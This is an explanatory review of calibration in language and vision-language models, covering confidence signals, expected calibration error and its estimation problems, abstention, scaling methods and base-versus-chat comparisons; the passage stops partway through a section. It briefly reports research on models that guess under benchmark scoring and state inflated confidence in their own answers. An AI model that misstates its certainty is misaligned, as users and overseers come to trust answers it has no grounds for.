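# Calibration error in language and vision-language models, and what abstention does to it

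## Confidence, calibration and the option not to answer

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea has long been used in weather forecasting and statistics, and it carries over to language models, which answer questions in text, and to vision-language models, which also handle images. Suppose a model gives each of its answers a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is correct. If the model is calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right, and the same agreement holds at every other confidence level. A model is overconfident when fewer answers are right than its confidence implies, and underconfident when more are.

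Calibration can only be measured over a batch of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It also depends on the questions, so the same model may be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on medical exams. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, where zero is perfect.

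### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is separate from calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a reader pick out the wrong answers. It lacks ranking ability, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

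Researchers usually measure ranking ability with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it is "indifferent to calibration", as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues put it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

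Three invented systems make the difference concrete. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| System | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.99 on the 70 right answers, 0.98 on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.90 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.40 on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

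The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome, scored 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and ranking. System B ranks its answers perfectly but has the worst calibration, because it is right 70 percent of the time at a confidence near 0.99. Its ECE is 0.29 when confidences of 0.98 and 0.99 are grouped together. System B would work very well for anyone who knew to set a threshold between those two values, while System C is useful as it is.

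Measured calibration error depends on accuracy as well as calibration. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that give every answer a confidence of 1.0. If one is right 60 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, their calibration errors are 0.4 and 0.1. The same effect appeared in real models. Across 40 comparisons of model pairs, the greater one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). This matters for abstention because abstaining usually raises the accuracy of the answers that remain.

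### Base models and post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, the developer builds a reward from their preferences, and further training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

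Pretraining should encourage calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a base model that is 70 percent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering the probability of its favoured answers on those questions would reduce its prediction error, and a well-trained model should have few such easy improvements left. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement from a certain family remains. They conjecture that pretraining produces such a model, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

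Tian, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answers instead of matching how often each possible answer occurs. Test scoring can also encourage guessing, because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise similar model that admits uncertainty under this rule, so developers who optimize for the score end up with models that guess.

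### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways, most directly from token probabilities. The model assigns each token in its answer a probability given everything before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. The method is straightforward for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. It is harder to apply to open questions, because the same answer can have different probabilities depending on its wording, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris".

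Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a signal that avoids this problem. They give the model the question again with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of "True" as the confidence, which they call P(True). When the prompt had no solved examples, the values were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Including solved examples improved calibration.

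Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its text, as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain". Tian and colleagues used a survey of 123 people to convert such phrases to numbers.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, without asking the model to assess itself. They ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and if seven of the replies amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.7. To count replies by meaning, Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model reduce each one to a short answer. Readers also judge how confident a model is from its hedging and refusals, but neither provides a numerical score.

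Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute all four signals, but users of commercial models often cannot see token probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists them as unsupported whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. That interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns the field empty. P(True) in its original form also requires token probabilities, though Tian and colleagues approximated it by asking repeatedly and counting the replies of "True". Measuring agreement requires only the ability to ask, and pay for, the same question many times. Anyone who can read the reply can use verbalized confidence, and in practice most users and most automated systems have to rely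 on it.

### Why the signals disagree

A model's token probabilities and the confidence it states in writing are different quantities, and training affects them differently, so one can be well calibrated while the other is far off. Pretraining pushes token probabilities toward observed frequencies. It does not similarly reward the model for writing "90%" only beside answers that are right nine times in ten, because the model generates that number like any other text. Post-training can then distort the token probabilities while leaving the written numbers better calibrated.

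Tian and colleagues found roughly this with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on a set of science exam questions. Its ECE was 0.256 for agreement among ten samples and 0.312 for P(True), but fell to 0.065 when the model listed four guesses and stated a probability for each. Stated confidence is not always the better signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters), asked simply for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Two signals based on token probabilities can also differ in calibration. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Phi-2 had an ECE of 0.134 on a science test when confidence came from the average likelihood of the answer, and 0.064 when it came from a true-or-false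 self-check.

Comparing confidence across prompts can mix two effects, since a new prompt may change the answer as well as the confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) separated them for five open models on four sets of questions. It held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and measured the token probability of that answer after different preceding text. The probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer by asking for a guess and a probability.

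The average ECE was about 0.31 in both cases, but the score was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set in the first case and too high in all 20 in the second. Ranking also improved: the average AUROC for token probability rose from 0.568, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence, to 0.757. Saying that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little without specifying the signal, the prompt and the questions.

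### Models that handle images

Vision-language models come in two families, one of which has fewer signals of confidence. CLIP-type models, named after OpenAI's 2021 system, match images to labels. One network turns the image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and another does the same for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog". The model scores each label by how closely its vector aligns with the image's. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the top label's probability serves as the confidence.

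A CLIP-type model does not generate text, so it cannot be asked how confident it is or whether a proposed answer is correct. Repeated runs on the same image and labels give the same result. The model's confidence depends on the list of labels, and removing a close competitor raises the probabilities of the remaining labels for the same image.

Generative vision-language models answer questions about images by converting the image into a form that a language model can process alongside the question. The language model then writes the reply. All four signals are available for these models, with the same complications as in text.

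### Abstention

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make a model abstain, or withhold an answer. In the first, the model answers every question and an external rule withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. In the second, the model learns during training when to decline. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. An operator can change a threshold at any time, but a trained model has a single built-in answering rate, and TruthRL's rate barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained with different rewards for abstaining.

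The outcome is measured by the answer rate, which is the share of questions answered, and the error rate among answered questions. If system C from the table withholds every answer with a confidence below 0.5, it answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of them wrong. Its answer rate is 60 percent, and its error rate among answered questions is 10 percent, down from 30 percent when it answered everything. The threshold withholds 24 wrong answers but also 16 correct ones. System A can't reduce its error rate this way, because any threshold keeps all of its answers or none. Both systems are perfectly calibrated and differ only in how well their confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

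The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on them are not much use separately. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5 percent of questions, with 99 percent accuracy, to one that answers 80 percent, with 90 percent accuracy. Out of all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05 percent against 8 percent), but the second gives far more right ones (72 percent against 4.95 percent). It is still unclear which model abstains better. A fair comparison would hold the answer rate fixed, because the second model might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

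Rejecting some inputs to reduce errors on the rest is an older idea than today's language models. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built a classifier that rejects as many inputs as necessary to meet an error rate chosen by the user. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the classifier answered for almost 60 percent of the images. For those images, they could guarantee with 99.9 percent probability that the true label would be missing from its top five guesses at most 2 percent of the time. Work on vision-language models came later, and the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) still listed them among future directions for research on abstention.

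The word "coverage" has two meanings in this literature. Papers on abstention use it for the answer rate, and call the error rate among answered questions "risk" or "selective risk". In conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that return a list of candidate answers called a prediction set, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. Some papers use both meanings. For example, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports the coverage of its prediction sets and also a "risk-coverage curve", in which coverage is the fraction of questions answered.

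*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) uses "coverage" for two different quantities when it compares a conformal method with an abstaining one on sorting requests by intent. The conformal method reached 90.4 percent coverage, the share of its prediction sets that contained the true intent, with an average of 1.67 candidates per set. The abstaining method reached 94.0 percent coverage, the share of requests it answered, with a single prediction for each. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the abstaining method is better. From here on, this report calls the first quantity "conformal coverage" and the second "answer rate".

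Abstention can clearly lower the error rate among answered questions, but its effect on calibration is harder to determine. The developers of Conformalized Abstention Policy claimed in 2025 that their method cut calibration error by 70 to 85 percent. The method may have made the confidence numbers more accurate, or it may have withheld the answers whose confidence was furthest off, leaving ECE to average over the rest. System B is an extreme case of the second explanation. Withholding every answer with confidence below 0.985 lowers its ECE from 0.29 to 0.01 without changing any of the confidence numbers.

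## What expected calibration error measures

The exact definition of expected calibration error (ECE) is:

ECE = E | P(correct given confidence) − confidence |

P(correct given confidence) is the share of answers at a given confidence that are correct, among all the questions the model might face. The vertical bars drop the sign of the gap between that share and the confidence, so overconfidence and underconfidence both count as error. E averages the gaps, weighting each confidence level by how often it occurs.

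Nobody can compute this number directly from a test. A model that can output any value between 0 and 1 may give a confidence of 0.8314 to a single answer, and one answer is not enough to estimate accuracy at that level. Researchers therefore pool answers with similar confidence into groups called bins. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cut the range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins of equal width and used an estimator that Naeini and colleagues had published in 2015:

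ECE ≈ sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

### A worked case

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence values.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 too high | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 too low | 0.02 |

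With one bin for each value, ECE is 0.07. With the same 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.76 and the accuracy is 0.73, so ECE is only 0.03. It is lower because the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.5 now partly cancel. Splitting a bin can raise the measured ECE but never lower it, because gaps in opposite directions cancel only inside a bin.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, showing a pattern that ECE reduces to a single number. A perfectly calibrated system's points fall on the diagonal. Here the points are (0.5, 0.6), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.8), which form a line flatter than the diagonal because the system's confidence varies more than its accuracy. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a reader cannot calculate ECE from the diagram alone.

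Replacing every confidence with 0.73, the overall accuracy, would reduce this system's ECE to zero. But its AUROC would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, leaving it with no ranking ability, like system A in the earlier table.

### Two errors in opposite directions

The cancellation inside bins makes the estimate too low. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that for any choice of bins, and any model whose confidence varies continuously from 0 to 1, there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On these data, the model is overconfident on half of each bin and underconfident on the other half. They also adjusted the confidence of an image classifier on ImageNet and measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high.

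Chance makes the ECE estimate too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers in a bin, all with a confidence of 0.5, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in 25 coin tosses. It can't be exactly 12.5, so the bin always shows a gap, and the expected gap is about 0.08. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. For a calibrated bin of n answers at confidence p, the expected gap is roughly √(2p(1 − p) ÷ (πn)), so halving it takes four times as many answers.

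In the worked case, a perfectly calibrated system that gave the same 50, 30 and 20 answers at confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would still have an expected ECE of about 0.054, because the test is small. The measured 0.07 is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence that the system is miscalibrated. Abstention makes the problem worse because selective calibration error (ECE computed only over the questions a system answered) uses fewer answers.

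Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generated artificial test sets from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The usual estimator was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 examples, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. Many language-model benchmarks have between a few hundred and a few thousand questions, so small differences in ECE on them may be noise.

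### Why published figures are hard to compare

Using more bins reduces cancellation but adds noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test and depends on the model's confidence scores. They describe 15 equal-width bins as the most common choice, but other papers use 10.

The choice matters more for language models that state their confidence, because they use few distinct values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its confidence ratings. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, used only 21 different values. It gave a confidence of 95 on 42 percent of the questions and got 85 percent of those right.

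When so many answers share a value, moving a bin's edge slightly can put a large share of them in a different bin. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dai and Wang report a relative change in ECE of up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 bins. Their table shows a 24 percent change, from 0.082 to 0.102.

The placement of the bins had an even larger effect. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, while equal-frequency bins (also called equal-mass) each hold the same number of answers. With ten bins, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 using equal-width bins and 0.051 using equal-frequency bins, for identical answers and confidences. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-frequency bins less biased for image classifiers, whose scores are nearly continuous. But here about 40 percent of the answers share one confidence value, so bins that each hold a tenth of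 the answers must split them, and the result depends on how the software handles ties. When a model uses only a few values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin, as in the worked case. This prevents errors at different confidence levels from canceling out, though estimates for rare values remain noisy.

Papers also differ in which probabilities they check. Most check only the probability of the top answer. Others check every option, which matters when a user acts on the less likely ones, as a doctor might with a 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.9 on every four-option question and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly. The top answer is correct 80 percent of the time, and the other three options share the remaining 20 percent equally. The model's ECE is 0.1 for the top answer. Over all four options, the gaps between probability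 and accuracy add up to 0.2 and average 0.05. Some papers report the sum and others the average.

Some papers average the squared gaps instead of the absolute gaps, and some of these then take the square root. The worked example gives 0.07 with absolute gaps, 0.007 with squared gaps and 0.084 after taking the root. Kumar et al. and Roelofs et al. mostly use the square-root version, so their figures aren't directly comparable with ordinary ECE. The choice of confidence signal, covered earlier, also affects the result.

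ECE also depends on who or what grades the answers. Grading is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for open ones. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open-weight models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. Two people graded every open answer, and a third settled their disagreements. Many studies use another language model as the grader, which is cheaper but adds its own errors.

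Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that grading errors generally bias ECE and that a larger test does not remove the bias. If a grader marks 10 percent of correct answers as wrong and never marks a wrong answer as correct, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.9 appears to be right 81 percent of the time, and its measured ECE is 0.09. Their correction uses estimates of how often each grader makes each kind of mistake to adjust the labels. It requires several graders with independent errors, or two such graders and further assumptions. Graders built on similar language models may well make the same mistakes, in which case their errors are not independent.

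### Repairs to the estimate

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem showing that no estimator can solve the problem completely. If a model's confidence can take any value in an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there are data on which its average result is wrong by about 0.125 or more on the squared scale, no matter how large the test set is. Every fix therefore either assumes something about how accuracy varies with confidence or estimates a related quantity instead.

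The oldest repair comes from meteorology and subtracts the part of the error that chance would produce. For each bin of n answers with accuracy a, it replaces the squared gap with

(confidence − a)² − a(1 − a) ÷ (n − 1)

In the worked case, this lowers the squared error from 0.007 to 0.0007, so chance could account for nearly all of the original estimate. Kumar and colleagues proved that the debiased estimate needs far fewer examples than the plain one when there are many bins, because the number required grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. Their proof covers only squared error. For ordinary ECE, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee. Debiasing also doesn't correct for opposite gaps that cancel inside a bin, and it can produce a negative number.

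ECESweep, which Roelofs and colleagues introduced, chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-frequency bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The idea is that a drop in accuracy at higher confidence is probably noise from bins that have become too small. On realistic simulated data, ECESweep's average bias was about 30 percent smaller than the debiased estimate's, though the debiased estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models.

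ECESweep assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption for models trained to assign high probability to correct labels. Their argument does not obviously extend to confidence that a chatbot states as a number after post-training. Moore and colleagues used ECESweep for language models, but they computed confidence from token probabilities, where the assumption is more plausible.

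Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins by training a second model to predict, from the confidence alone, how likely an answer is to be correct. They split the test data into five parts, train the second model on four, and use it to make predictions for the fifth. If an answer's confidence is higher than the second model's prediction, the answer contributes its confidence minus the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). If the confidence is lower, it contributes the outcome minus the confidence. They repeat this for each part and average the results.

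V-ECE does not overestimate ECE on average and tends to underestimate it, because a mistake about the direction of a gap can only lower the expected result. In tests on 176 two-class classifiers with simulated labels, its median estimate was 84 percent of the true ECE. It was the most accurate method for squared error, though statistically tied with one of its variants, and it tied with plain equal-frequency binning for ordinary ECE. The classifiers used tabular data, so V-ECE's accuracy on language models' stated confidence is unknown. V-ECE has to train many small models, which takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 answers on a laptop.

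Chatterjee and Barber's own method, rankECE, needs neither bins nor a second model. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each result by that of the next answer in the list, adds up the products and divides by the number of answers:

rankECE = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (outcome − confidence) × (next outcome − next confidence)

Neighbours in the list have almost the same confidence. If the model is calibrated at that level, the positive and negative products cancel out on average. If it is overconfident by 0.1, each factor averages −0.1 and the product averages 0.01, the square of the gap. In expectation, the estimate is never above the true squared ECE, and it is only slightly below unless the gap rises and falls many times as confidence increases. On Amazon product reviews, the estimate was closer than binned estimates to the reference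 value for all four sentiment classifiers tested.

The method measures squared error, so its values can't be compared with published ECE figures. Its basic definition also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, which is untrue of a model that states a confidence of 95 on 42 percent of questions. Chatterjee and Barber give an extension that handles ties.

### The Brier score and its parts

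The Brier score needs no bins at all. It is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. When answers fall into groups that share a confidence, the score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = average of (confidence − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Both averages weight each group by its size. The first is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the groups have accuracies near 0 or 1, which happens when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The worked case has a Brier score of 0.198, with 0.007 from calibration and 0.191 from refinement.

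Refinement equals uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, here 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, here 0.006. A constant confidence of 0.73 has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.197, slightly better than the original system's 0.198. The original confidences carry some information about which answers are right, but their miscalibration raises the score slightly more than that information lowers it. Changing them to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would keep the information, remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.191.

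The Brier score therefore rewards an uninformative constant less than ECE does. However, its uncertainty term depends only on accuracy and dominates the total here, so a model that gets more answers right can have a better Brier score while being worse calibrated. This makes the separate terms more informative than the total.

### Lowering ECE without abstaining

The usual way to reduce ECE is to adjust the confidence numbers after training and keep every answer. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, starts from a raw score z and fits two numbers, a and b, on a calibration set of questions with known answers:

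new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

For a stated confidence c, z can be the log-odds, log(c ÷ (1 − c)). In the worked example, a = 0.45 and b = 0.4 change confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.80, 0.69 and 0.60, and ECE falls from 0.07 to less than 0.01. This result is optimistic because the same answers were used for fitting and testing, but it shows that a small adjustment may be enough. The adjustment doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

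Temperature scaling uses a single number, T. A classifier has a raw score, or logit, for every option, and the method divides them all by T before applying the softmax function:

confidence = exp(top score ÷ T) ÷ sum over options of exp(score ÷ T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The top option stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that with only two options, temperature scaling is logistic scaling with b = 0. It is simpler than logistic scaling with a free b, but less flexible. In the worked case, no temperature could change the confidence of 0.5, because its log-odds are zero.

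Once an image classifier labels almost all of its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce its loss by making it more confident, which leads to overconfidence on new images. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, was surprisingly effective at correcting this. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent. Matrix scaling, a much more flexible method, overfitted the calibration set and raised ECE to 25.5 percent. Temperature scaling helped less on a set of newsgroup documents, where ECE fell from 8.0 to 4.1 percent. On Reuters news stories, ECE started at 0.85 percent and rose slightly. Kumar and colleagues add that binned figures such as these understate the error that remains after scaling.

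With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question's options have scores of 2, 0 and −10, and another's have scores of 2.8, 0 and 0. Before scaling, the top answers have confidences of 0.88 and 0.89. At T = 4 these become 0.60 and 0.50, so the first answer now ranks above the second. A system that withholds its least confident answers might therefore withhold different ones after scaling, even though scaling doesn't change the answers.

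Scaling methods are the natural baseline for any claim that abstention improves calibration. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 example, fitting one parameter reduced ECE by 92 percent without withholding any answers. Like most abstention methods, though, scaling depends on a calibration set that resembles the questions the system will face.

### Questions about images

These formulas also apply to vision-language models, because they use only a confidence and a record of whether the answer was correct. Temperature scaling works on the label scores of a CLIP-type model as it does on those of an ordinary image classifier. Open-ended answers written by a vision-language model are as hard to grade as a text-only model's.

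ECE does not show how an error arose. A model asked for the difference between two bars in a chart may misread a bar's height, which is a perception error, or read both heights correctly and subtract wrongly, which is a reasoning error. Either way, ECE counts one wrong answer at some confidence. Two models can therefore have identical reliability diagrams even if one mostly misreads charts and the other mostly makes arithmetic mistakes. Separating the two kinds of error requires extra information, such as the model's answers to simple questions about what the image contains, or its answers when it receives an accurate written description instead of the image. ECE also does not show whether the model's confidence depends on its reasoning.

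Mixing the two kinds of question can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about blurred photographs and 50 about clear charts, all with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 30 of the photograph questions and all of the chart questions right, so it is overconfident by 0.2 on the photographs and underconfident by 0.2 on the charts. Overall it is right 80 percent of the time, so its ECE is zero. Finer bins can't reveal the problem, because all 100 answers have the same confidence, but calculating ECE separately for photographs and charts would.

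## Language models compared before and after post-training

Testing the same model before and after post-training is the most direct way to learn how post-training affects calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early, often-cited comparison of this kind. OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-4 the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used the token probability of each answer letter as the confidence. The pretrained model's reliability diagram followed the diagonal closely, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, ECE was 0.074.

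Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change in calibration, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. But the comparison can't show which part of post-training was responsible. OpenAI disclosed that it had used RLHF but withheld further details of the training. It also published the result for only one model, on a subset of one benchmark.

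### Six models in three forms

A chat model normally receives questions through a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Comparing a base model with a chat model therefore usually changes both the training and the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two by testing six open-weight models in three setups: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned version with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned version with its chat template. "Instruction-tuned" here covers everything the developer did after pretraining, including any reinforcement learning. Confidence came from the token probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU.

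| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base → chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% → 74% |

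Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Each raised ECE in all six models. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template. Higher accuracy tends to go with lower ECE, but the damage to calibration outweighed that effect.

Individual models vary widely around these averages. Llama 3.1 70B's calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 0.062 to 0.421. The base models' errors were much closer together, so most of the variation between the chat models arose in post-training. In each family, the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one after post-training, though three pairs are too few to establish a rule.

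Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers all four options of every question, including those the model did not choose, but the published numbers don't quite fit that description. Averaged over four options, the Brier score for one question can be at most 0.5 if the model's top answer is wrong and 0.25 if it is right. Gemma 3 4B was right on 58 percent of the questions, so its average could not exceed about 0.35, but the reported score is 0.416. The figures look more like they were calculated on the top answer alone. In that case, an ECE of 0.421 is about what a model would get if it were certain of every answer and right 58 percent of the time. The ECE values can still be compared across the three forms of each model, but not reliably with those from other studies.

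### Asking the model how confident it is

The same team then asked for confidence explicitly, using P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how likely that option was to be correct. The table gives the average ECE across the six models. Its last two rows come from a further test that varied who appeared to have given the answer.

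| Form of the model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer in the assistant's message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Tuning raised ECE for every model with all three methods. The template had a less consistent effect. With P(True), it lowered ECE in Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models, and raised it in the other three. ECE fell from 0.280 to 0.233 in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 0.240 to 0.318 in Gemma 3 27B.

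The errors are so large partly because the models rated each option separately. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100 percent. When the answers appeared in the assistant's message, the average total was between about 198 and 315 percent, depending on the method. A total of 315 percent means an average confidence of 0.79, but only a quarter of the options are correct, so ECE must be at least 0.54.

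In the ownership test, the researchers placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's message, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. ECE was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. ECE was higher for answers in the assistant's message in all 18 combinations of model and method, though three of these differences were not statistically significant.

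Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own message as a sign that it was confident enough to choose it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead make a model more confident in the user's answers. The bias also appeared on grade-school maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, but its strength varied. When answers were in the assistant's message, ECE was higher by about a point or less with each method for Qwen3 30B on the maths problems, and by 8 to 11 points for GPT-5.2 on MMLU.

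This test is a true intervention because the model and the answer stay the same, but it changes slightly more than the apparent author. The prompts for stated confidence use "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, and the instructions before the question also differ. The test therefore shows that the framing causes part of the overconfidence, but not how much comes from authorship alone.

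Moving the answer to the user's message is also a remedy that needs no retraining. With phrases, it brought average ECE below that of the base models. Assigning every option a confidence of 0.25, which gives no information about which option is correct, yields an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. After the answer was moved, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only phrases scored better than this baseline.

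### When base models are calibrated

These comparisons treat post-training as a single step, but researchers have proposed more specific causes of calibration error within it. They tested two by changing the suspected cause and keeping the rest of the training nearly the same. These were reward models that favour high stated confidence, and supervised training that treats one continuation as the only right one. The evidence for three other proposed causes (preference collapse, a loss of feature diversity and the scoring of "I don't know") is consistent with them but does not establish them. One experiment rewarded a model for agreeing with users and found no clear effect on calibration.

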